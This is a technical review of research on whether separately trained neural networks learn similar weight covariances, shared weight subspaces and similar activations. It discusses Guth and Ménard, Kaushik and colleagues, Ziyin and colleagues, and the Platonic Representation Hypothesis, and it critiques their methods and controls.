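Training changes channel weights, like spatial filters, in proportion to their inputs. For one image with input $\phi$, neuron $i$'s weights change by $-\eta\,g_i\,\phi$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. Multiplying each neuron's change by its own transpose and adding over the neurons gives

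$$\eta^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,\phi\,\phi^{\top}.$$

If the size of $g$ were unrelated to $\phi$, the average of this matrix over all images would be proportional to the covariance of the activations (without subtracting the mean). The weights would then gain the most variance in the directions where the input varies most.

Labels affect the weights through $g$. If $g_i$ is usually negative for ships and positive for other pictures, the neuron's weights drift towards the difference between the average activations for ships and for everything else. The activations may not vary much in this direction. The weight covariance should therefore reflect both the input statistics and the task.

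To test how much of the weight covariance the inputs account for, Guth and colleagues took layers 2, 4 and 6 of the seven-layer scattering network and projected each layer's weights onto a limited number of directions. They then measured how much variance and accuracy remained. The leading eigenvectors of the weight covariance are the best possible directions for this. The leading principal components of the input activations did nearly as well, particularly in the early layers, and much better than random directions.

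Guth and colleagues call the principal components unsupervised information because they can be computed without labels. But the activations came from trained networks, so labels had already influenced them. The result also concerns a subspace rather than individual eigenvectors, so the weights could lie almost entirely within the first 30 principal components of the activations and still favour quite different directions within that space.

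For networks trained on random labels, Maennel and colleagues gave a stronger argument, which uses symmetry to explain the link between first-layer weights and image statistics. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with covariance $\Sigma$, and the labels are assigned at random. Reversing every input along one eigenvector of $\Sigma$ gives a dataset that is just as likely as the original. The random initial weights are also just as likely after the same reversal. The distribution of trained weights must therefore have this symmetry, so the reversal leaves their covariance unchanged.

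The same is true for every eigenvector of $\Sigma$. If the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are all distinct, the weight covariance must have the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$. Its eigenvalues can differ from those of $\Sigma$, so a direction with high variance in the inputs need not have high variance in the weights.

The argument fails with true labels, because reversing the inputs changes which inputs go with which label. Photographs also aren't Gaussian. But the argument shows that weights can have a shared structure even if the network has learned nothing about what is in the pictures.

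### Accounts based on gradients

The covariance of a network's inputs doesn't show which variations matter for its task. Suppose one input channel measures brightness, with a variance of 100, and another measures a colour contrast, with a variance of 1. If only the colour contrast helps with classification, the network should give it large weights, even though brightness accounts for almost all of the input variance.

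Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed an account that includes the task. They relate the weight covariance to the average gradient outer product,

$$W^{\top}W \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{\phi} f\,(\nabla_{\phi} f)^{\top}\big],$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\nabla_{\phi} f$ measures how much the output changes when the layer's input changes. If $f$ equals the colour contrast in the example, the gradient is (0, 1) for every picture, so the formula assigns all the weight variance to the second channel. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that this approximates weight covariances better than activations alone do.

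Part of this agreement, however, follows from the chain rule. The gradient with respect to a layer's input is $W^{\top}$ times the gradient with respect to its output, so the right-hand side is $W^{\top}MW$, where $M$ is the average outer product of the output gradients. If $M$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the two sides match whatever the weights are. A high correlation between them therefore does not by itself show that gradients shaped the weights.

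Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, raise another objection. Suppose we multiply a network's outputs by an invertible matrix and adjust the loss function to undo the change. The training problem stays the same, but the formula predicts different weights. They avoid this by using the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output.

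Their own hypothesis connects three matrices in each layer: $W^{\top}W$, the activation covariance $H$, and the covariance $G$ of the loss gradients with respect to the layer's input. They argue that noisy training steps keep adding variance while weight decay keeps removing it. Once the two balance, and if the sizes of the activations and gradients vary little between examples, the matrices satisfy

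$$W^{\top}W + c_1 H = c_2 G$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. At a local minimum of the loss, all three matrices are proportional to each other.

If this were true of Guth and Ménard's networks, each layer's weight covariance would be a rescaled copy of its activation covariance. But the proof needs weight decay, which Guth and Ménard switched off. Ziyin and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives the whole input. In the fully connected layers at the end of a ResNet-18, correlations between the matrices exceeded 0.7 early in training. In a six-layer fully connected network, all the relationships were strong when weight decay was high. When it was low, $W^{\top}W$ still matched $G$ well but matched $H$ much less closely. The low-decay network is the closest match to Guth and Ménard's training, and its results support gradients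 more than activations as a predictor of the weights.

### Identical activations without identical weights

The same group later proposed a theory of why separately trained networks have similar activations. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other non-linear step. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives the argument in more detail.

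A two-layer linear network computes $h = W_1x$ and then $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $T$, the weights $TW_1$ and $W_2T^{-1}$ give the same output, but the activations become $Th$, which is generally not a rotation of $h$. The loss alone therefore doesn't make two networks' activations match up to a rotation, and for almost all pairs of optimal solutions they don't.

Stochastic gradient descent doesn't treat these solutions equally. Because it takes steps of finite size on small samples of data, it also tends to reduce the average squared gradient. If the remaining error $r$ is independent of the input, this quantity is

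$$4\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert W_2^{\top}r\rVert^2 \;+\; 4\,\mathbb{E}\lVert r\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

Making $h$ smaller reduces the second term but requires a larger $W_2$ to give the same output, which increases the first term. The best compromise determines the activations up to a rotation. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this holds for any number of layers and for networks of different widths and depths. Every hidden layer in one network then matches every hidden layer in the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

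This result doesn't make the weights universal, because networks with perfectly matching activations can still have different first-layer weights. The theory explicitly allows the second network to receive each example in a distorted form, $Zx$, where $Z$ is an invertible matrix. To produce the same activations, its first-layer weights must be $W_1Z^{-1}$ up to a rotation and a change of scale, so their covariance can be quite different from the first network's.

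Guth and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of the weight covariances in trained CNNs fell roughly exponentially with rank. If each hidden layer's activations were a rotated and rescaled copy of the previous layer's, the weights between them would only rotate and rescale, so their covariance would have equal eigenvalues in every direction that the activations use. These weights would match across networks but contain little information.

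The theory also doesn't cover the main comparison across datasets, because it assumes that the two networks learn from different versions of the same examples, with the same labels, whereas CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain different pictures. Ziyin and Chuang cite earlier work that found no match between networks trained on completely unrelated data. The proof also requires a network's errors to be independent of its input, but an image classifier makes larger errors on some pictures than on others.

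The group's 2024 proof requires weight decay, but in their 2025 theory, Ziyin and colleagues show that activations generally stop matching across different versions of the data if weight decay alone selects the solution. Guth and Ménard trained with noisy steps and no weight decay, which is closer to the conditions of the 2025 theory.

### Does weight similarity only restate activation similarity?

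The link between activations and weights makes it harder to argue that similar weights explain similar activations. If a layer's weight covariance is a function of its activation covariance, similar activations would automatically produce similar weight covariances.

Suppose the first network's input to a layer has covariance $\Sigma$, and the second network's activations are the first's after a rotation $A$. The second covariance is then $A\Sigma A^{\top}$. Suppose also that training sets the weight covariance to $C = F(\Sigma)$, where $F$ follows the same rule in every coordinate system. For example, $F$ might keep the 30 directions with the most variance and discard the rest. The second network's weight covariance is then

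$$C' = F(A\Sigma A^{\top}) = A\,F(\Sigma)\,A^{\top} = A\,C\,A^{\top}.$$

This is what Guth and Ménard look for after alignment. Their procedure would show perfect agreement, apart from sampling noise, but anyone who had compared the activations could have predicted that result.

The problem remains even if we assume nothing about training. Before the ReLU, the dot product of a layer's outputs for two images is $n\,\phi(x)^{\top}C\,\phi(y)$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. Suppose two networks of equal width have inputs to this layer that match up to a rotation, and these dot products are equal for every pair of images. Their weight covariances must then match in every direction in which the inputs vary. They can still differ in unused directions, as in the earlier example of two channels with equal values on every photograph. Conversely, if the inputs and covariances match, so do the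 dot products. Since each similarity can be derived from the other, neither is more fundamental in this sense.

Both could result from the similar statistics of photographs in different collections. These should lead the first layers of two networks to develop similar weight covariances. The layers' activations would then be similar, which would lead to similar covariances in the second layer, and so on. Guth and colleagues describe an "unsupervised" rainbow network built this way, in which the covariance of each layer's inputs approximates its weight covariance. In their measurements, though, they replaced the directions in only one layer of a trained network at a time. Building the whole network this way and measuring its accuracy would show how accurate a network can be when its weight covariances come from image statistics alone.

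The pattern across depth is consistent with this explanation. Activations predict the weight directions best in early layers, where networks trained on different datasets also agree most. But the pattern is also consistent with Guth and Ménard's view that later layers have to suit the classes in each dataset.

The best reply to the objection is the comparison between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. Both saw the same ImageNet pictures, but the similarity of their channel weights was only about 0.2, so image statistics alone can't determine the covariances. The first layer would provide the clearest evidence, because both networks have the same pictures and frozen filters there, and therefore the same inputs to the channel weights. Any difference in that layer beyond sampling noise must come from the labels or from the longer training on random labels.

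The reply is weaker for later layers, because labels may change a layer's activations and the weights may follow. Guth and Ménard don't report how well they could align the activations of the true-label and random-label networks. If the alignment was poor, the score would be low even if the same rule connected activations to weights in both networks. Morcos and colleagues found similar early activations, but this doesn't settle the question, because canonical correlation can be high even when no rotation matches the activations well.

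One way to separate the two effects is to train a layer twice on top of the same frozen lower layers, once with true labels and once with random ones, for the same number of passes. The layer's inputs would then be identical, so if its weight covariances differed more between these runs than between two runs with the same labels, the extra difference would have to come from the labels.

The claim about different datasets needs another control, which researchers could run on networks they have already trained. For each layer of the first network, they would keep the variance of the weights along each principal component of the input activations and set the correlations between components to zero. The resulting substitute covariance retains only what the layer's inputs and the amount of learning along each component can explain. They would then align this substitute with the second network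 and score it the same way as the real covariance.

For example, suppose two layers have each learned only one direction, an equal mix of the first two principal components. After alignment, the real covariances have a Bures-Wasserstein cosine of 1. The substitute has equal variance along the two components and no correlation between them, so its cosine with the second layer is 0.71. The difference would be evidence that both layers had learned the same combination, which their input covariances don't determine. If the substitutes scored as high as the real covariances when comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the agreement in weights would add nothing to the agreement in activations. Clearly lower scores would mean that the networks share something each layer learned beyond the statistics of its inputs.

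## Shared weight subspaces in large collections of models

Guth and Ménard compared a few networks of one design. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,100 models, including image classifiers, image generators and language models. They argue that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared subspace, largely regardless of their starting weights and training data. This subspace is defined by a small set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the weights of any network in the collection.

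This claim is stronger than Guth and Ménard's because it concerns the raw weights, without any rotation to align the networks' coordinates. Some of the supporting experiments use networks trained from scratch, and others use networks that probably started from the same pretrained weights.

### Projecting networks onto common directions

The method works on one layer at a time and requires that layer to have the same shape in every network. Kaushik and colleagues stack the layer's weights from all the networks into a block, subtract a mean $\mu$, and flatten the block into a matrix along one of its sides. They use a singular value decomposition of this matrix to find the principal directions, then keep the leading ones, either a fixed number or enough to account for a chosen share of the variance. They can repeat this along the other sides of the block, but most of their experiments use only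 one or two sides. When they use one side, the method is ordinary principal component analysis.

If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the directions they keep, the projected version of a weight vector $w$ is

$$\hat{w} = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle w-\mu,\, u_j\rangle\, u_j.$$

All the networks share the mean and the directions, but each has its own coefficients $\langle w-\mu, u_j\rangle$. For example, with a mean of zero and the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the weights (4, 3) have a coefficient of 4.8 and project to (2.88, 3.84). The researchers put the projected weights back into the network and measure how much accuracy remains. They leave the last layer and at least the first layer unchanged because those layers vary with the task.

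The table shows the main vision results. A network is "seen" if its weights helped to determine the directions and "unseen" if they did not.

| Networks | Starting weights | Test | Original accuracy | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNet-50s | Some pretrained, some random | Seen | 90.89% | 87.58% |
| 9 ResNet-50s | Random | Seen | 81.00% | 78.26% |
| 9 ResNet-50s | Random | Unseen | 81.00% | 77.91% |
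| About 500 vision transformers | Probably pretrained in many cases | Seen | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 5 further vision transformers | Not stated | Unseen | 91.3% | 87.8% |

The average for the five ResNets hides a large difference between datasets. Accuracy on pet breeds fell from 93.48% to 83.81%, while the networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and satellite images lost 3 percentage points or less. Kaushik and colleagues kept 16 directions for the transformers. The loss on seen networks was much smaller than the spread between networks, but the 3.5-point loss on unseen networks was not.

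The nine ResNets are the most relevant to Guth and Ménard's claim, because they all started from random weights. Their training sets were also more varied than Guth and Ménard's. Besides ImageNet and CIFAR, they included scenes, plant and animal species, faces, radiology scans and digits from house numbers. To test each network as an unseen one, the researchers found the directions using only the other eight.

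### What the ResNet test leaves unchanged

The appendix shows that this test covers only spatial patterns. Kaushik and colleagues treated each k by k spatial filter as a separate sample and pooled the filters of all the networks, much as Guth and Ménard pooled the filters within a layer. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, so the test can find at most nine directions for filters of that size.

Most convolutional layers in a ResNet-50 have no spatial patterns. After the first layer, 16 have 3 by 3 filters and 36 have 1 by 1 filters, which only mix channels. A 1 by 1 filter is a single number, so one direction reproduces it exactly. If the researchers applied the method as they describe it, the projection left these 36 layers unchanged, and they contain slightly more than half of the convolutional weights. In the other 16 layers, each filter kept its own coefficients, calculated from the tested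 network. Most of the information about how the network mixes channels therefore survived even in the "unseen" test.

The appendix gives the share of variance kept for the results in the table, 80%, but not the number of directions. We can estimate that number from another experiment in the appendix, in which the researchers projected the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house-number networks and then trained the coefficients further. They report 1.28 million coefficients when they kept 60% of the variance, 1.64 million at 70% and 2.10 million at 80%. The 3 by 3 layers of a ResNet-50 contain about 1.26 million filters. If all the coefficients belong to these filters, the networks kept an average of about 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 directions out of nine.

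Networks can thus lose most of the variety in their spatial filters and still work fairly well. However, keeping only 60% of the variance reduced the average accuracy of unseen networks to 56.69%, while keeping 95% left it at 80.85%, almost the same as for the original networks.

At 80%, it made little difference whether the tested network had helped determine the directions. This is good evidence that different datasets lead to much the same spatial patterns, and it adds an accuracy measurement to a comparison that Guth and Ménard made by eye. However, some of the unseen tests were fairly easy. When the researchers left out the ImageNet network, they still had one trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and when they left out the CIFAR-10 network, they still had one trained on CIFAR-100. They did not test the accuracy of the radiology or face network after projection.

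Symmetry and smoothness could also account for much of the agreement. A simple control would be to project the networks onto patterns from a smooth, symmetric covariance specified by hand, without any training. If accuracy stayed just as high, the result would not depend on anything specific that the other eight networks had learned.

An experiment with 20 image generators has the same limitation. The generators were StyleGAN2 networks for subjects such as faces, artwork and maps, and most were apparently trained from scratch. Kaushik and colleagues again projected only the spatial filters, in nine of 13 layers, and kept 90% of the variance. The average Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, fell only from 3.208 to 3.204. But the images changed noticeably. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10% of the brightness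 range. The result still extends the evidence on spatial patterns to image generation.

### The effect of shared starting weights

The transformer experiment used whole weight matrices, so it does test how networks combine their inputs, but many of the transformers may have started from the same weights. Kaushik and colleagues downloaded about 500 of them, unfiltered, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. An early version of the paper described them as randomly initialised, but many of the model names in its appendix begin with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a widely used pretrained transformer, and others include "finetuned" or "transfer-learning". These names suggest, though they don't prove, that many people took a public network and trained it a little further on their own pictures.

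Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network have similar weights. Suppose the pretrained weights have a squared length of 100, and each fine-tuned copy adds a change with a squared length of 1. Suppose also that these changes are perpendicular to each other and to the pretrained weights, so that fine-tuning on different tasks has nothing in common. The direction of the pretrained weights would still account for 100/101, or about 99%, of each network's squared length. A plot of the variance along each direction would show the steep drop that Kaushik and colleagues take as evidence of a universal subspace.

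Subtracting the mean could remove this effect, depending on the kind of mean. Subtracting the average of each weight across the 500 networks removes most of the pretrained weights from the stack. In the example, the changes would then be spread evenly over 499 directions, and the first 16 would capture only about 3% of the remaining variance. A steep drop in variance across directions would then be evidence that the changes had something in common. But subtracting a single average for the whole block, or one average per column, leaves most of the pretrained network in. The paper describes the mean as "over all entries" in its algorithm and as one value per feature in its account of language models, and neither kind of mean would clearly remove the shared starting weights.

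The accuracy figures are not conclusive even with the right kind of mean, because the projection adds $\mu$ back. The average of 500 slightly changed copies of one network is close to the original, so a projected network would resemble the pretrained one even if its coefficients were all zero.

The study needs a baseline that uses only the pretrained network. One could project each fine-tuned transformer's weights onto the same number of leading directions from the pretrained network, keeping the transformer's own first and last layers. A simpler version would put the pretrained weights between those layers. If either matched the 94.1% on seen networks and 87.8% on unseen ones, the other 500 networks would have added nothing. There is some reason to expect these baselines to do well. *Revisiting the Role of Pretrained Weights in Model Merging*, a study of how to combine fine-tuned models,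 found that the part of the pretrained weights along their dominant singular vectors is essential for generalising across tasks.

In an experiment on new tasks, Kaushik and colleagues fixed four shared directions per layer of a vision transformer and trained only the coefficients, about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. Accuracy was 90.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% after full training, and 90.1% on a dataset of flowers, compared with 98.8%. The 10,000 numbers can't include the final classifier, which has about 77,000 weights for CIFAR-100. This experiment also lacks an obvious baseline, a new classifier trained on top of the unchanged pretrained network.

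Language models also show how strongly a common starting point affects the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a paper on identifying a model's ancestry from its weights, compared models that shared a base but had different further training. Measures based on weight magnitude gave similarities close to 1 for all of them, but the directions of the weights still distinguished one kind of further training from another. The traces of fine-tuning can therefore be easy to miss next to what the models inherited.

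### Why random starts are a harder test

Transformers trained from different random weights would probably not share a subspace in this analysis, even if they had learned the same thing. Kaushik and colleagues make sure the weight matrices have matching shapes, but they don't align the networks' activations as Guth and Ménard do.

The two tiny networks from the beginning show the problem. Their second-layer weights, (3, 1) and (1, 3), differ only because their hidden neurons are in opposite orders. The mean of these weights is (2, 2), and they vary only along the direction (1, −1), which reflects nothing except the order of the neurons. With hundreds of neurons in random orders, each network would add its own such directions. Fine-tuned copies of one network don't have this problem, because they inherit its neuron order.

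*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) argues that removing this freedom in the coordinates gives a principled way to compare independently trained networks. It cites a 2016 study of CNNs that found common subspaces in different networks but no common basis vectors within them. Individual directions in one network therefore need not match those in another.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested networks trained from scratch, which is their best reply. The ResNet test covers only spatial patterns, so it needs no alignment but can't show that raw channel directions match.

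The only test on whole weight matrices from networks trained from scratch used 20 networks that generate three-dimensional shapes, each trained on a different shape. The researchers kept enough shared directions to explain 95% of the variance, and they computed those directions from a set that included the tested networks. With enough directions, a method would pass this test even if the 20 networks had nothing in common, because it could store each one's weights. The average error against the true shape still rose from 0.051 to 0.087, and the large spread in the errors suggests that a few shapes came out badly.

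Low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, provide better evidence that fine-tuning itself changes weights along common directions. An adapter leaves a pretrained model's weights frozen and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ is added to a layer's weights. Because the adapter contains only the change made by fine-tuning, the pretrained weights can't dominate the analysis. Kaushik and colleagues collected 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and projected unseen adapters onto directions computed from the others. They scored the model's answers by how much they overlapped with reference answers.

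| Adapters used to find the directions | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, no projection | 73.7 |

Directions from the leftover variance did much worse, so the leading directions hold useful information about new tasks. The slow rise suggests that fifty tasks are too few to find these leading directions. Because every adapter belongs to the same pretrained model and uses its coordinates, the result supports universality only across tasks learned from one starting point.

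The researchers acknowledge another problem with coordinates. For any invertible matrix $R$, the pairs $(B, A)$ and $(BR, R^{-1}A)$ contain different numbers but have the same product, so they change the model in the same way. The analysis therefore depends on which pair people stored. Analysing $BA$ directly would avoid this.

### What the theory assumes

The paper's mathematical results don't show that what holds for networks with shared starting weights also holds for networks with random ones. The main theorem concerns the functions that networks learn. It assumes that the ideal solutions to different tasks vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and shows that these directions can be estimated from $T$ trained networks. The error from having few tasks shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the error from imperfect training remains. The theorem thus explains how to find a shared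 subspace if one exists. To get from functions back to weights, the paper uses a linear approximation around a single starting point, $\theta_0$, which suits fine-tuned copies of one network.

A separate theorem covers two networks trained independently on samples from the same data. Let $d_\ell$ be the distance between their leading weight subspaces in layer $\ell$. Then, with high probability,

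$$d_\ell \le \frac{2}{\delta_\ell}\big(2\varepsilon_\ell + L_\ell\, d_{\ell-1}\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the sampling error, $\delta_\ell$ is the gap between the eigenvalues that are kept and those that are not, and $L_\ell$ limits how much differences in one layer affect the next. The proof assumes that a layer's leading weight directions are exactly the leading principal components of its inputs. This is a strict version of the link between activations and weights that Guth and colleagues found to hold only approximately. Kaushik and colleagues describe proving it for broad classes of nonlinear networks as an open problem.

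The theorem also assumes that if two networks have the same weight subspace in one layer, the inputs to their next layers have the same covariance. Reordering a layer's neurons breaks this assumption because it leaves the layer's input directions unchanged but rearranges the axes of the next layer's input. The theorem therefore applies only to networks whose coordinates already match, and random initialization doesn't make them match.

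Kaushik and colleagues are more cautious in places than their title suggests. They write that more controlled experiments could separate the effects of individual factors, and that they haven't verified their idea of an ideal subspace for each architecture. They also found no way to compare subspaces across architectures. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI systems should learn to generate network weights, cites the result as a possible explanation of transfer learning but calls it "still preliminary". No one seems to have independently replicated the result yet. A useful replication would train a few dozen small transformers from different random weights and run the analysis both with and without alignment.

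So far, the two projects provide evidence for different parts of a universal encoding. Guth and Ménard's evidence on channel directions is more direct, because they align networks that started from different random weights. But they didn't test whether one network still works when restricted to another's channel directions. Kaushik and colleagues measured accuracy after projection, and for a much wider range of models, but their evidence from networks trained from random starts concerns spatial patterns.

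### Shared directions and shared eigenvalue shapes

Trained networks can also resemble each other in how their eigenvalues are distributed. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed an account of this called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Researchers using it fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, so that the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$ is

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

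A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. If $\alpha$ is 3, for example, the 40th-largest eigenvalue is about half the 10th-largest. Martin and colleagues have linked these exponents to how well networks perform on new data.

Rotating a layer's inputs changes its eigenvectors but not its eigenvalues, so researchers can compare exponents without aligning the networks. For the same reason, equal exponents are not evidence of shared directions. For example, the covariance matrix at the start has eigenvalues 4 and 1 along the two diagonals. A matrix with variances of 4 and 1 along the axes has the same eigenvalues, but its leading direction is 45 degrees away. Guth and Ménard, by contrast, claim that networks share directions even when their eigenvalues differ.

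Kaushik and colleagues use the exponents to judge whether a collection of networks is good enough to find a shared subspace. They score a layer higher when the collection has more networks, when the networks' exponents agree more closely, and when those exponents are just above 2. The nine ResNets scored only 0.018 overall, so the researchers treat the accuracy after projection as roughly a lower bound on what a better collection would give.

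The score is a weak basis for that conclusion. With nine networks, it can't exceed 0.36 in any layer. If every network had an exponent of exactly 4, in the middle of the researchers' preferred range, the score would be 0.13, still below their usual cut-off of 0.2. They acknowledge that the score is a rough guide and doesn't measure how well the subspaces match.

It is also unclear how widely the power law applies. Guth and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of their CNNs decline roughly exponentially, which corresponds to a density proportional to $1/\lambda$. This is an exponent of 1, outside the preferred range of 2 to 6. The two descriptions come from different networks and may fit different parts of the spectrum, so fitting both to the same CNNs would be a better test.

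## How similar the activations of different vision networks are

Kaushik and colleagues found no way to compare weight subspaces across architectures, and Guth and Ménard studied only one type of network. Researchers can compare activations across architectures more easily, because any two vision networks can process the same pictures, whatever the shape of their weights. Most of the evidence that networks of different designs learn similar things therefore comes from activations. Researchers disagree about how to interpret that evidence, and three papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether networks really become more alike as they improve.

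### Measuring similarity

To compare two layers, researchers pass the same images through both networks and record the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and one column per channel. They then subtract the mean of each column. The similarity matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of the activations for every pair of images. Reordering or rotating the channels doesn't change this matrix, so researchers can compare $XX^{\top}$ with $YY^{\top}$ without first aligning the channels of the two networks.

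The most common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is the cosine between the two similarity matrices, treated as lists of numbers, and lies between 0 and 1.

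Suppose the images are a bright cat, a dark cat, a bright truck and a dark truck. In network A, one channel is 2 for cats and −2 for trucks, and another is 1 for bright pictures and −1 for dark ones. In network B, the first channel is 1 for cats and −1 for trucks, and the second is 2 for bright pictures and −2 for dark ones. Then $X^{\top}X$ has diagonal (16, 4), $Y^{\top}Y$ has (4, 16) and $X^{\top}Y$ has (8, 8), with zeros elsewhere. The CKA is 128/272, or 0.47.

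Rotation-based measures align $X$ with $Y$ as Guth and Ménard do, then score the fit, for example by the cosine between the rotated activations and $Y$. In the example, no rotation fits better than leaving the channels as they are, and the cosine is 16/20, or 0.8. Harvey and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this cosine equals the Bures-Wasserstein cosine between the two similarity matrices, so Guth and Ménard's measure for weights has an exact counterpart for activations.

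Two other measures matter for the dispute. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of images by distance in each network and correlates the rankings. Neighbour overlap is the share of each image's $k$ nearest images that are the same in both networks. The table shows the results of all of these measures, and of canonical correlation, for the four pictures.

| Measure | What it compares | Networks A and B |
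|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Directions, whatever their strength | 1 |
| Best rotation | Activations after rotation | 0.8 |
| RSA | Order of the distances between images | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Similarity matrices | 0.47 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 1$ | Each image's nearest neighbour | 0 |

The nearest-neighbour overlap is 0 because each cat's nearest neighbour is the other cat in network A but the truck of the same brightness in network B. So the same two layers can look identical or completely different, depending on the measure.

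### Networks that differ only in their random start

Early work looked for matches between single neurons. In 2015, Li and colleagues reported that only some neurons had a counterpart in networks trained from different random starts. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers and found that they agreed across random starts, more so in wider networks. In 2020, Mehrer and colleagues drew attention to the differences that remain between networks that are identical except for their random start.

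These results are compatible, since networks can agree substantially without agreeing completely. They also mean that a comparison between networks trained on different data needs a ceiling like Guth and Ménard's, measured between networks that differ only in their random initialization. Many of the larger comparisons of activations don't include one.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the activations of networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

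Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with various architectures, objectives and training sets. They grouped the networks by how well each transferred to the tasks in a standard benchmark, then measured the neighbour overlap within each group on Places-365, a dataset of scenes. Networks in the better groups overlapped more with each other. However, the experiment used existing networks and didn't control how they were trained, so the better ones may also have had more similar training. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences could make networks more alike.

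They also cite an earlier result closer to Guth and Ménard's question. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined part of a CNN trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places-365 through a small learned layer. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. The learned layer could stretch and shrink directions as well as rotate them, so this match is looser than the one Guth and Ménard require.

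Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised network that learns which observations occur close together in time. After successful training, the similarity of observations $a$ and $b$ is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c,$$

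where $f$ gives the activations and $c$ is a constant. If two observations occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is $c + 1.4$. Pictures and text that record the same events one-to-one have the same probabilities, so networks trained on either would end up with the same similarity matrix.

The proof doesn't cover Guth and Ménard's networks, which learned to classify single pictures. It also predicts agreement between datasets only if the same things occur together equally often in both, which may not be true of different photograph collections.

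Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision networks using captions and pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the vision networks. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or real disagreement.

### Correcting for width and depth

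Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence is an artefact of network size. Even two unrelated layers have a positive CKA, which grows with the ratio of channels to images. For two layers of independent random numbers with $d$ channels each and $n$ images, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 images, that gives 0.11 for 128 channels and 0.5 for 1,024 channels. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the number of channels. For $k$ neighbours it is $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 images.

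Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Depth can therefore inflate the score further, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and the highest of many chance values tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the images in one network, so that its activations no longer belong to the same pictures as the other's. They recompute the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, for many shuffles. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

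$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.375.

They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. The table shows how closely each measure tracked the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After correction |
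|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that networks converge on which images are near which others, but not on the overall geometry or even the distances between neighbours. It is a weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours.

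The paper's claim that global convergence "largely disappears" is a little strong, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a positive trend. Every pair in the test included a language model, so the test provides no direct evidence about pairs of vision networks. The inflation of CKA also affects vision networks, but it shrinks with more images. With 50,000 images, the two random layers with 1,024 channels would have a CKA of only 0.02.

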